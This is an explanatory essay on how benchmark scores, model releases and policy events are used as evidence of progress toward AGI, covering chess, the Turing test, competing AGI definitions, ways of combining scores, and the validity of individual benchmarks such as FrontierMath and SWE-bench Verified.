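# Using benchmark results and model releases as indicators of progress toward artificial general intelligence

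## What benchmark scores, model releases and policy events are asked to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the breadth of human mental ability, unlike one that can only play chess or translate documents. Definitions differ on how well the system must perform, on what range of tasks, and how to test it. There is no direct measure of how near AGI is, so people estimate it from test results, the timeline of model releases, and the actions of governments and companies.

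Most test results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A benchmark might contain 500 mathematics problems and use the percentage of correct answers as the score. The early 2025 Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares benchmarks to student exams. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, those with the best or nearly the best measured performance at the time. Models are tested inside a harness, the software that supplies the instructions (the "prompt"), limits the number of attempts, and sometimes provides tools such as a calculator or web browser, or a memory of earlier steps. The same model can get very different scores in two different harnesses.

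Listing successive models with their release dates and benchmark scores shows how performance has changed over time. Policy events, such as a government restricting chip exports, a legislature passing a law on frontier models, or a company announcing that AGI is close or withholding a model, are less direct evidence. They do not measure capabilities, but the people behind them sometimes know things that outsiders do not. Those people also sometimes have political or financial motives, such as winning an election or selling shares.

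Forecasters fit curves to this evidence to estimate when AGI will arrive or how likely it is. The companies that build the models use scores to guide development and to present the finished product. Governments use the evidence to judge how urgently they should regulate or spend. Investors want to know which company is ahead and whether the spending will pay off, and the press reports on all of it.

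Some of these uses need stronger evidence than others. An investor who only wants to know which of two models writes better code can manage with two comparable scores, but a forecaster who wants a date for AGI needs much more. David Rein, of the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, told Science News that company-reported benchmarks give reasonable information for comparisons like the investor's, though they "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world".

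### From a score to a distance

Suppose Ana is learning French and takes a 50-question test at the end of each month. She gets 20 questions right in March, 26 in April and 32 in May. Her brother calculates that she gains 6 questions a month and has 18 to go, so he predicts that she will speak fluent French by the end of August. His arithmetic is correct, but he has inferred her ability on the tested questions from her scores, her ability in French from that, a trend from those abilities, and her distance from fluency from the trend. Each step needed an assumption that the test results could not justify.

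He can infer from the score that Ana is able to answer the tested questions only if he assumes that she worked the answers out herself and wasn't just lucky. On a 50-question test, chance alone typically moves a score like hers by three or four questions either way, which is not much less than her monthly gain. For AI systems, the greater worry is usually contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the data from which a model learned. A related worry is that the developer may have had access to the test. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than a quarter of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Science News reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development and had access to the dataset while it was building o3. Outsiders could not easily tell how much of the score was due to that access.

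Ana's score shows ability in French only if the fifty questions represent the language. If they all test vocabulary, she may do well and still struggle to hold a conversation in a Paris café. People who do well at one skill often have some competence in related ones, and examiners rely on this. The assumption is much less safe for AI. Models of early 2025 could answer doctoral-level science questions and then miscount the r's in "strawberry". A total score doesn't show where such gaps are. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, complained to Science News that many developers publish a single accuracy figure per benchmark, with no breakdown of which kinds of question the model got wrong.

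To establish a trend, the brother needs the March, April and May papers to be equally hard, and he needs Ana to have sat them under the same conditions. He also needs each extra question to represent the same amount of French, whether it takes her from 20 to 21 or from 49 to 50, an assumption most language learners would reject. In AI, the test, the harness and the computing budget may all change between models. Five points near the top of a benchmark may also represent far more or far less progress than five points in the middle.

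Estimating the remaining distance to a goal requires the most assumptions. To predict that a language learner will be fluent by August from their test scores, we have to assume that 50 out of 50 means fluency and that the learner will keep improving at the same pace. Strictly, a perfect score shows only that the learner answered every question on the test correctly. Estimating the distance to AGI similarly requires a definition of AGI in the same units as the trend and some reason to expect the trend to continue. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer and computer scientist, told Science News that because the goal is so poorly defined, "there's also no roadmap for reaching it".

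Headlines often combine claims about whether AI systems are improving, how fast they are improving, and how far they are from AGI, but the same results can support these claims to different degrees. Ana's three results are decent evidence that her French is getting better, weak evidence of how fast, and close to worthless as evidence about August. Refuting the brother's forecast also wouldn't show that she has stopped improving.

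### Chess

Chess was the first famous indicator to fail in this way. According to the Computer History Museum, many founders of computing and AI were interested in chess as a marker of intelligence, among them Alan Turing, Claude Shannon, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He wrote that the programs that could do it would be "programs of general intelligence", and might decline a game because they would rather talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes the passage and recalls that it seemed far-fetched to him even at the time.

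If Hofstadter had been right, a computer's win over the world chess champion would have been an excellent sign of AGI. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5, having lost to him 4–2 the year before. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) explains how the machine worked. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, gave each position at the end of a line a numerical value, and chose the move that led to the best value against the strongest replies. A general-purpose computer searched the first moves of each line, and 480 purpose-built chess chips searched the later ones. The valuation used more than 8,000 features of a position, such as the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns, and the team spent most of the time between the two matches designing and tuning it. In searches longer than a minute, the system averaged 126 million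 positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives a round figure of 200 million for Deep Blue and 2 for Kasparov. The match was close despite this difference, which suggests that the two chose their moves in quite different ways.

Deep Blue's score accurately showed that it could play chess at the champion's level. Its ancestor Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, searched about 700,000 positions a second. Search speed rose roughly 180-fold over the next nine years. The mistake would be to infer general ability from skill at chess. Davis wrote between the two matches that the machine had no capacity for learning or abstraction and could not even say what checkmate is. Extending the trend in speed from Deep Thought to Deep Blue would have forecast the date of a chess victory fairly well but given no information about AGI.

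Davis still thought that Hofstadter was right about something deeper. In 1996 Kasparov had worked out the machine's weaknesses and exploited them, and Davis thought the program lacked this power of abstraction. He accepted that a later machine might win anyway, and one did a year afterwards. Hofstadter himself later said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. According to a Stanford University notice for a 1997 symposium, the computer scientist Monroe Newborn argued instead that programs like Deep Blue are "thinking" when they play. Even if he is right, the prediction concerned generality, and a machine that thinks only about chess is no nearer to AGI because its play counts as thinking.

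### The Turing test

Conversation looks like a better indicator than chess, since people can talk about anything. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, set aside the question "Can machines think?" as a quarrel over definitions and replaced it with a game. In the now-standard form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and then says which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell. *Understanding Is a Process* (2022) identifies the underlying assumption that the ability to take part in natural conversation is evidence of intelligent behaviour.

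Turing left no agreed pass mark, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes several rival scoring rules. One takes a 30% threshold from Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes, though *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, not the criterion. Another rule requires the machine to do better than chance at passing for the human. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of judges at an event at the Royal Society in London, and press reports announced a pass. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) recounts that it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, changed the subject often and made typing errors. Its score was enough under the 30% threshold but well short of 50%. In a later test, in which each interrogator spoke to one witness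 at a time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was judged human 49.7% of the time. That is about chance, and below the human baseline of 66%, which *Who are you?* gives as the rate for real people in the same test.

The strongest result so far comes from the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used the standard game, with both the human and the AI witness present. The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added an experiment. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. Interrogators questioned both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The researchers registered their hypotheses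 in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was included as a check, because if interrogators could not identify even ELIZA as a machine, a score near 50% would only show that they were guessing. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some context such as recent news. The "persona" prompt also told it to act as a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and liked using slang. The figures below give the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

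| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, interrogators picked it over the real person in nearly three out of four games. Five minutes may be too short a test, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of fifteen minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Interrogators chose GPT-5 in 59% of its games and ELIZA in 17%. These results show that, with suitable instructions, current models can pass for a person in a short typed conversation with a layperson. Whether experts, or people with money at stake, would do better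 over several hours remains open.

It does not settle whether the models have a general ability. The best reason is in the table, where GPT-4o, which can write essays and computer programs, did only as well under the plain prompt as ELIZA, which follows a script about sixty years old. A measure of general intelligence would almost certainly separate them. The interrogators' behaviour is another reason for doubt. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and one of the reasons associated with correct verdicts was that a witness had *not* known something. The harness also had a large effect, since changing only the prompt raised GPT-4.5 from 36% to 73%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

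*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) is more critical, arguing that such passes show only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test, one in which humans do poorly. Jones and Bergen partly answer this objection. In their design the machine competes directly with a real person, so to reach 50% it has to seem more human than its rival half the time, and they doubt that superficial tricks alone could achieve that. This is a fair defence of the result as a measure of imitation. They largely concede the point about intelligence, suggesting that the test measures "humanlikeness", or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. The score is sound but, unlike with chess, there is doubt about which ability it measures.

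### The order of work

Anyone who wants to do better than Ana's brother first needs a definition of AGI that a test could show has been met, because without one there is no way to measure how far away AGI is. The next step is to work out what a single score supports, and what contamination, the harness or chance may have contributed to it. ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles designed as a signal of general intelligence, is a good case to practise on. The last step is to examine dates, first in a record of model releases and then in the record of laws, warnings and company declarations, which is harder to interpret.

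Scores from different tests cannot simply be added together. Researchers can combine many benchmarks statistically into one index, or measure tasks by how long they take skilled people. Either method gives a series to which they can fit a trend to see whether progress is speeding up. They need that trend before they can sensibly estimate the distance to AGI and judge how much to rely on the estimate.

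## Choosing a definition of AGI that can be tested

The phrase "the breadth of human mental ability" is too vague to use as a test for AGI. It leaves open which humans a system should be compared with, and a system might match a typical school leaver but fall far short of a typical surgeon. A tester would also need to know which tasks to set, how well the system must do on them, and whether a very good result on one makes up for a very poor result on another. Researchers, companies and forecasters have answered these questions so differently that the same system can be AGI under one definition and far from it under another.

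### Levels and faculties

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid of generality and performance. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance falls into one of six levels, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises. Level 0 is no AI at all. Level 1, "emerging", is about as good as an unskilled person. Levels 2 to 4, "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Level 5, "superhuman", outperforms everyone. "Skilled" adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate English speakers. Deep Blue is a virtuoso narrow system on this grid, a rating that recognises its strength at chess without implying anything about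 AGI.

Morris and colleagues define "competent AGI" as a system that reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. They did not fix the list of tasks, so two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a model meets it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds that they were willing to change the definition if researchers learned to measure things that nobody can measure yet, such as the processes inside a model. That is sensible in a research programme, but a forecaster who has committed to a date needs a fixed definition.

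Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the eight. People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and the tasks would stay private so that no model could train on them. The human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. If a model outscored 620 of 1,000 of these adults on the attention tasks, it would be at the 62nd percentile for attention.

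The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the median on all ten to do well in many real-world settings, and a system below the median on even one to struggle in some. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but it is surely well below half.

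For now this is a plan for a test. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are fully public, which leaves them open to contamination.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical results. It defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well.

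Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among smaller abilities. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A common-sense question might be "What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete?" There is no fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a model by hand, with help from the best tests available at the time.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points still missing |
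|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

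Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn from recent experience and keep what was learned. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores for only these two models. The 57% score therefore describes a model released in August 2025 and is out of date as a measure of the state of AI a year later.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that this definition has a basis its proponents cannot change, because psychologists identified the domains without considering how AI would be judged. It also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues still had to use their own judgement in adapting human tests to machines, weighting the domains and combining the results.

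These choices change the total a good deal. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a list of sixteen broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. Restoring those six at equal weight would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 36% if it scored zero on them. Hendrycks and colleagues left them out because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) treats the body as central to human cognition and gives sensorimotor ability half of the total. A system with a perfect intellect and no body would score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and 50% on the LAPITHS scale. Speed is worth a tenth of the AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network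 connections.

### Definitions by work and by forecasting question

Many people care more about how AI will affect their jobs than about the nature of its mind. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that such a system must be good at many kinds of work and do them without a person directing every action. "Most" is difficult to define because it depends on whether one counts occupations, hours or wages. It also depends on whether one includes physical work, since nursing, driving and building are a large part of the economy.

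Existing tests cover only parts of this. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows. Neither percentage shows how Astra compares with an office worker. Test results can also conflict about progress. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor's position on GDPval-AA v2, a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, although OpenAI's figures showed gains in most areas.

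The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, sets a stricter standard. To count as AGI, a system must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and translators, but only half of air traffic controllers, would not qualify.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, needs criteria that a stranger can check. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to do four things:

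- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition;
- get at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
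- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The question on the "first general AI system" has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against interrogators who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a detailed model car by following the instructions, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each.

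These criteria are admirably concrete, but such specific criteria have drawbacks. A system could prove new theorems and still fail to count as "weakly general" because nobody had tested it on a 1984 video game. The limit on SAT papers made sense when researchers chose small training sets by hand, but even the developer of a model trained on much of the web might struggle to show that its training data included fewer than ten.

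| Definition | Compared with | Range | Condition for meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Skilled adults | Cognitive tasks | 50th percentile on most |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education | Ten faculties | A profile, with no single pass mark |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten domains, none physical | 100% |
| OpenAI's Charter | Humans | Economically valuable work | Better at most of it, with high autonomy |
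| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professionals | Mainly non-physical occupations | Better in every one |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Fixed pass marks | Conversation, robotics, exams, programming | All four |

### How the combining rule changes the answer

Suppose system A scores 100% on nine of ten abilities and 5% on the tenth, while system B scores 80% on all ten. Which system is closer to AGI?

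| Rule | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by ten | 90.5% | 80% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the tenth root | 74% | 80% |
| Harmonic mean | Divide ten by the sum of the reciprocals | 34% | 80% |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 5% | 80% |

Only the mean puts A ahead. The mean reflects every improvement, and no single bad test decides the result, but nine high scores can hide an ability that is almost missing. The minimum makes sense if the abilities depend on one another, as planning a long project depends on remembering yesterday's decisions. But nine abilities could improve for years without raising the minimum, and an error in one test could determine the whole score. The geometric mean is a compromise that rewards proportional gains. If A's weak score doubles to 10%, the mean rises by half a point and the geometric mean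 by about five points.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed replacing the mean that Hendrycks and colleagues use. He starts from a formula that covers all four rules, where *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the scores on *n* abilities:

AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *sₙ*ᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

This is the ordinary mean when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity. The lower *p* is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. GPT-5's ordinary mean in his table is 58%, one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give, and its geometric mean is 16%.

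The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1%, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. He also simulates a model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for storage, which raises the arithmetic mean by three points and the geometric mean to about 55%. A measure this sensitive to small differences near zero needs very accurate tests at the bottom of the scale. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to the roughly 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but the two scales are unrelated, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

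A zero for memory seems to matter more than a zero for sight, and no rule that treats all ten abilities alike can reflect that. A blind mathematician might score zero on visual processing, and then both the minimum and the strict geometric mean would give her a general intelligence score of zero, which is absurd. But Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, needed care for the rest of his life even though he kept a normal IQ.

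The exam condition in the harder Metaculus question requires an average score of 90% and a minimum score of 75%. System A would meet the first requirement and fail the second. The average is good enough to tell whether models are improving, but it is hard to claim that a system *is* AGI without also setting a minimum score, at least for the abilities that most others depend on.

### Why "57% of AGI" does not mean 57% of the work

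GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, which came out about two and a half years earlier. Reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning contributed 17 of those points and can add only three more. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed gained nothing, and they account for 23 of the 43 points still missing. Projecting that the missing points would take about another three and a half years at the same pace assumes that scores in the domains that gained nothing will start to rise just as the others reach their maximum.

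The points count abilities, and there is no reason for each to take the same amount of work, so the remaining 43 points could take far more than 43% of the total work or far less. Researchers had been working on AI for about seventy years when GPT-4 reached 27 points, and the next 30 took less than three years. If someone found a good way for models to store what they learn, a single release might gain ten points, and working memory and retrieval might improve too.

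### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that Astra was AGI, without giving a definition or a test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) compares the public evidence on Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. These include the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain; the Employment Test, which requires it to do jobs that people are paid for; and the Coffee Test, which requires it to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

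Astra's clearest success is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that come without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It has plenty of room to improve on other benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where it scored 57.2%. It would be wrong to call such a score a failure, though, because none of these benchmarks has an agreed pass mark for AGI.

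For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. This matters little for the Turing test, since GPT-4.5 had already done better than the human witnesses in Jones and Bergen's experiment. It is a bigger problem for other evidence, because AGI is usually defined as *one* system with many abilities, and combining the best results of several models would describe a system that doesn't exist. For example, OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a different, more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

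Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on what may be the hardest test on the list. Its ten tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying that no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. This was his own judgement, not the result of a formal trial, and he has bet on the outcome.

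Other proposed abilities had no direct evaluation on Astra. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* describes how the AGI Society separated direct results, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. It concluded that the published evidence did not yet support the claim that Astra was AGI. Diario TI points out that a missing test does not prove an inability. This evidence therefore leaves open whether Astra is AGI.

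### Moved goalposts

A common complaint is that sceptics change the definition of AGI each time a machine meets it. The complaint predates today's models. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) repeats a joke among researchers that an AI problem stops being of interest to AGI once someone solves it. The consultancy Forrester revived the complaint over Astra in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which accuses Marcus of helping to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then turning to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The criticism is partly fair, since hardly any well-educated adult could write a Pulitzer-worthy book, as one task requires. But Marcus and Brundage had agreed on the tasks at the end of 2024, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra.

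Forrester had published its own criteria in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Its analysts concluded that Astra met the first stage, "competent AGI". They found the tool-building convincing, but the model loses what it learns when a session ends, and its collaboration is unreliable. Forrester was right to set its criteria in advance, but its first stage only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which gives up the breadth that makes AGI general. *Levels of AGI* uses the term "Competent AGI" for a much higher standard.

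The sceptics' best reply is that passing a test may show that the test was a poor definition of AGI. Deep Blue's win in 1997 discredited chess as a sign of general intelligence, and it would have been silly to declare AGI then for the sake of consistency. But sceptics can give this reply after every success, so anyone who rejects a passed test should be able to name an ability that the test was meant to indicate and show that the system lacks it, preferably on tasks that ordinary people can do. If they can't, it is fair to accuse them of moving the goalposts.

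It also helps to state a test's limits before anyone passes it. According to Live Science, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said the organisation had made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Because that caveat came before Astra's score, it can't be dismissed as an excuse made up afterwards.

Another option is to fix the rules and keep the tasks secret. The DeepLearning.AI article *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge can design any experience without revealing it in advance to the AI or the human subject. Developers could not train for particular questions, and critics would have no fixed list of tasks to replace once a system had mastered it. However, results would be difficult to compare, since one judge's tasks may be much harder than another's. Such a test could support a claim that a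 system has reached AGI, but it would be a poor way to measure how much one model had improved on the last.

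## Checking what a single benchmark score supports

In June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The figure comes from *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and runs the benchmark. Epoch AI tests models on the 41 Tier 4 problems it keeps private, so 88% means 36 correct answers.

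Anyone using this score as evidence about AGI should first ask what ability it is supposed to measure. They should then check whether the problems represent that ability, whether the official answers are right, and whether the model had already seen the problems. They should also consider how Epoch AI ran the test, how well people do on the same problems, and how much luck could have affected the result.

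### What ability the score is supposed to show

A test can directly measure how many questions from a certain textbook a model answers correctly, but not an abstract ability such as mathematical reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls the textbook accuracy a criterion and the reasoning ability a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured.

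Their example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They think it is reasonable to infer that the model can also answer linear algebra textbook questions, but much riskier to infer that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Even the first inference needs checking, because Olympiad problems require only school mathematics and linear algebra is usually a university subject.

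The same approach works for Fable 5's score:

| Claim based on the 88% | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 solved 36 of these 41 problems | A correct answer key and an honest run |
| It can solve most problems of this kind | Similar results on new problems |
| It is useful to research mathematicians | Records of what mathematicians achieve with it |
| It reasons about mathematics as well as an expert | Tests of the rest of the job, such as writing proofs, with experts taking them too |
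| It is close to AGI | A definition of AGI, and tests of every other ability in the definition |

FrontierMath can help with the first two claims but not much with the others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model answers each problem by submitting a short program that returns the solution, often a whole number. The marking is therefore objective, but it doesn't cover the reasoning, and research mathematicians spend much of their time on proofs.

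The usual problem at this stage is a claim worded more broadly than the test can justify, such as one that describes a set of contest answers as "reasoning". Such wording can have legal consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, and developers of such models have extra obligations.

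### Whether the tasks represent the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no benchmark can stand for general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. It has a whole room for carrots, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues compare general benchmarks to this museum. Particular people assemble a finite collection from whatever is available, and the field then treats it as the whole of vision or language.

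Raji and colleagues' main cases are ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a group of English comprehension tasks. ImageNet had 20 times as many categories as the most popular earlier datasets, and some researchers took progress on it as progress towards general-purpose AI. Raji and colleagues reply that size doesn't make a collection representative. A real test of a general ability would need tasks chosen systematically, ideally from a theory of that ability.

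A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions because the pollster can pick them at random from a list. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence, and benchmark builders seldom pick tasks at random even where they could.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers build benchmarks. The team started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

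| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with people | 32.4% |
| Some random sampling of tasks | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered concepts whose meaning is disputed, so only about 41% of the benchmarks began with a widely accepted definition. These percentages are rough because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. They also cover papers published up to 2024, and practice may have improved since.

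Poor sampling of test questions often shows when a change that should make no difference lowers the score. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model could score well and still make mistakes with longer numbers.

Comparing a benchmark with others can also suggest that it measures something other than intended. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. A benchmark that measures social bias should rank models much as other bias benchmarks do, but the accuracy score of BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, ranked them more like the reasoning benchmarks did. The paper also found that this score is often the only bias result companies report for a new model, so readers may be learning about the model's reasoning instead.

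### Whether the official answers are right

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the repair. It must fix the bug, and hidden automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and discard the bad ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

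OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that were not in the bug report. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair would fail if the model named the function something else. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the bug report. One bug report described a single problem, but the original programmer had fixed three and the tests covered all three.

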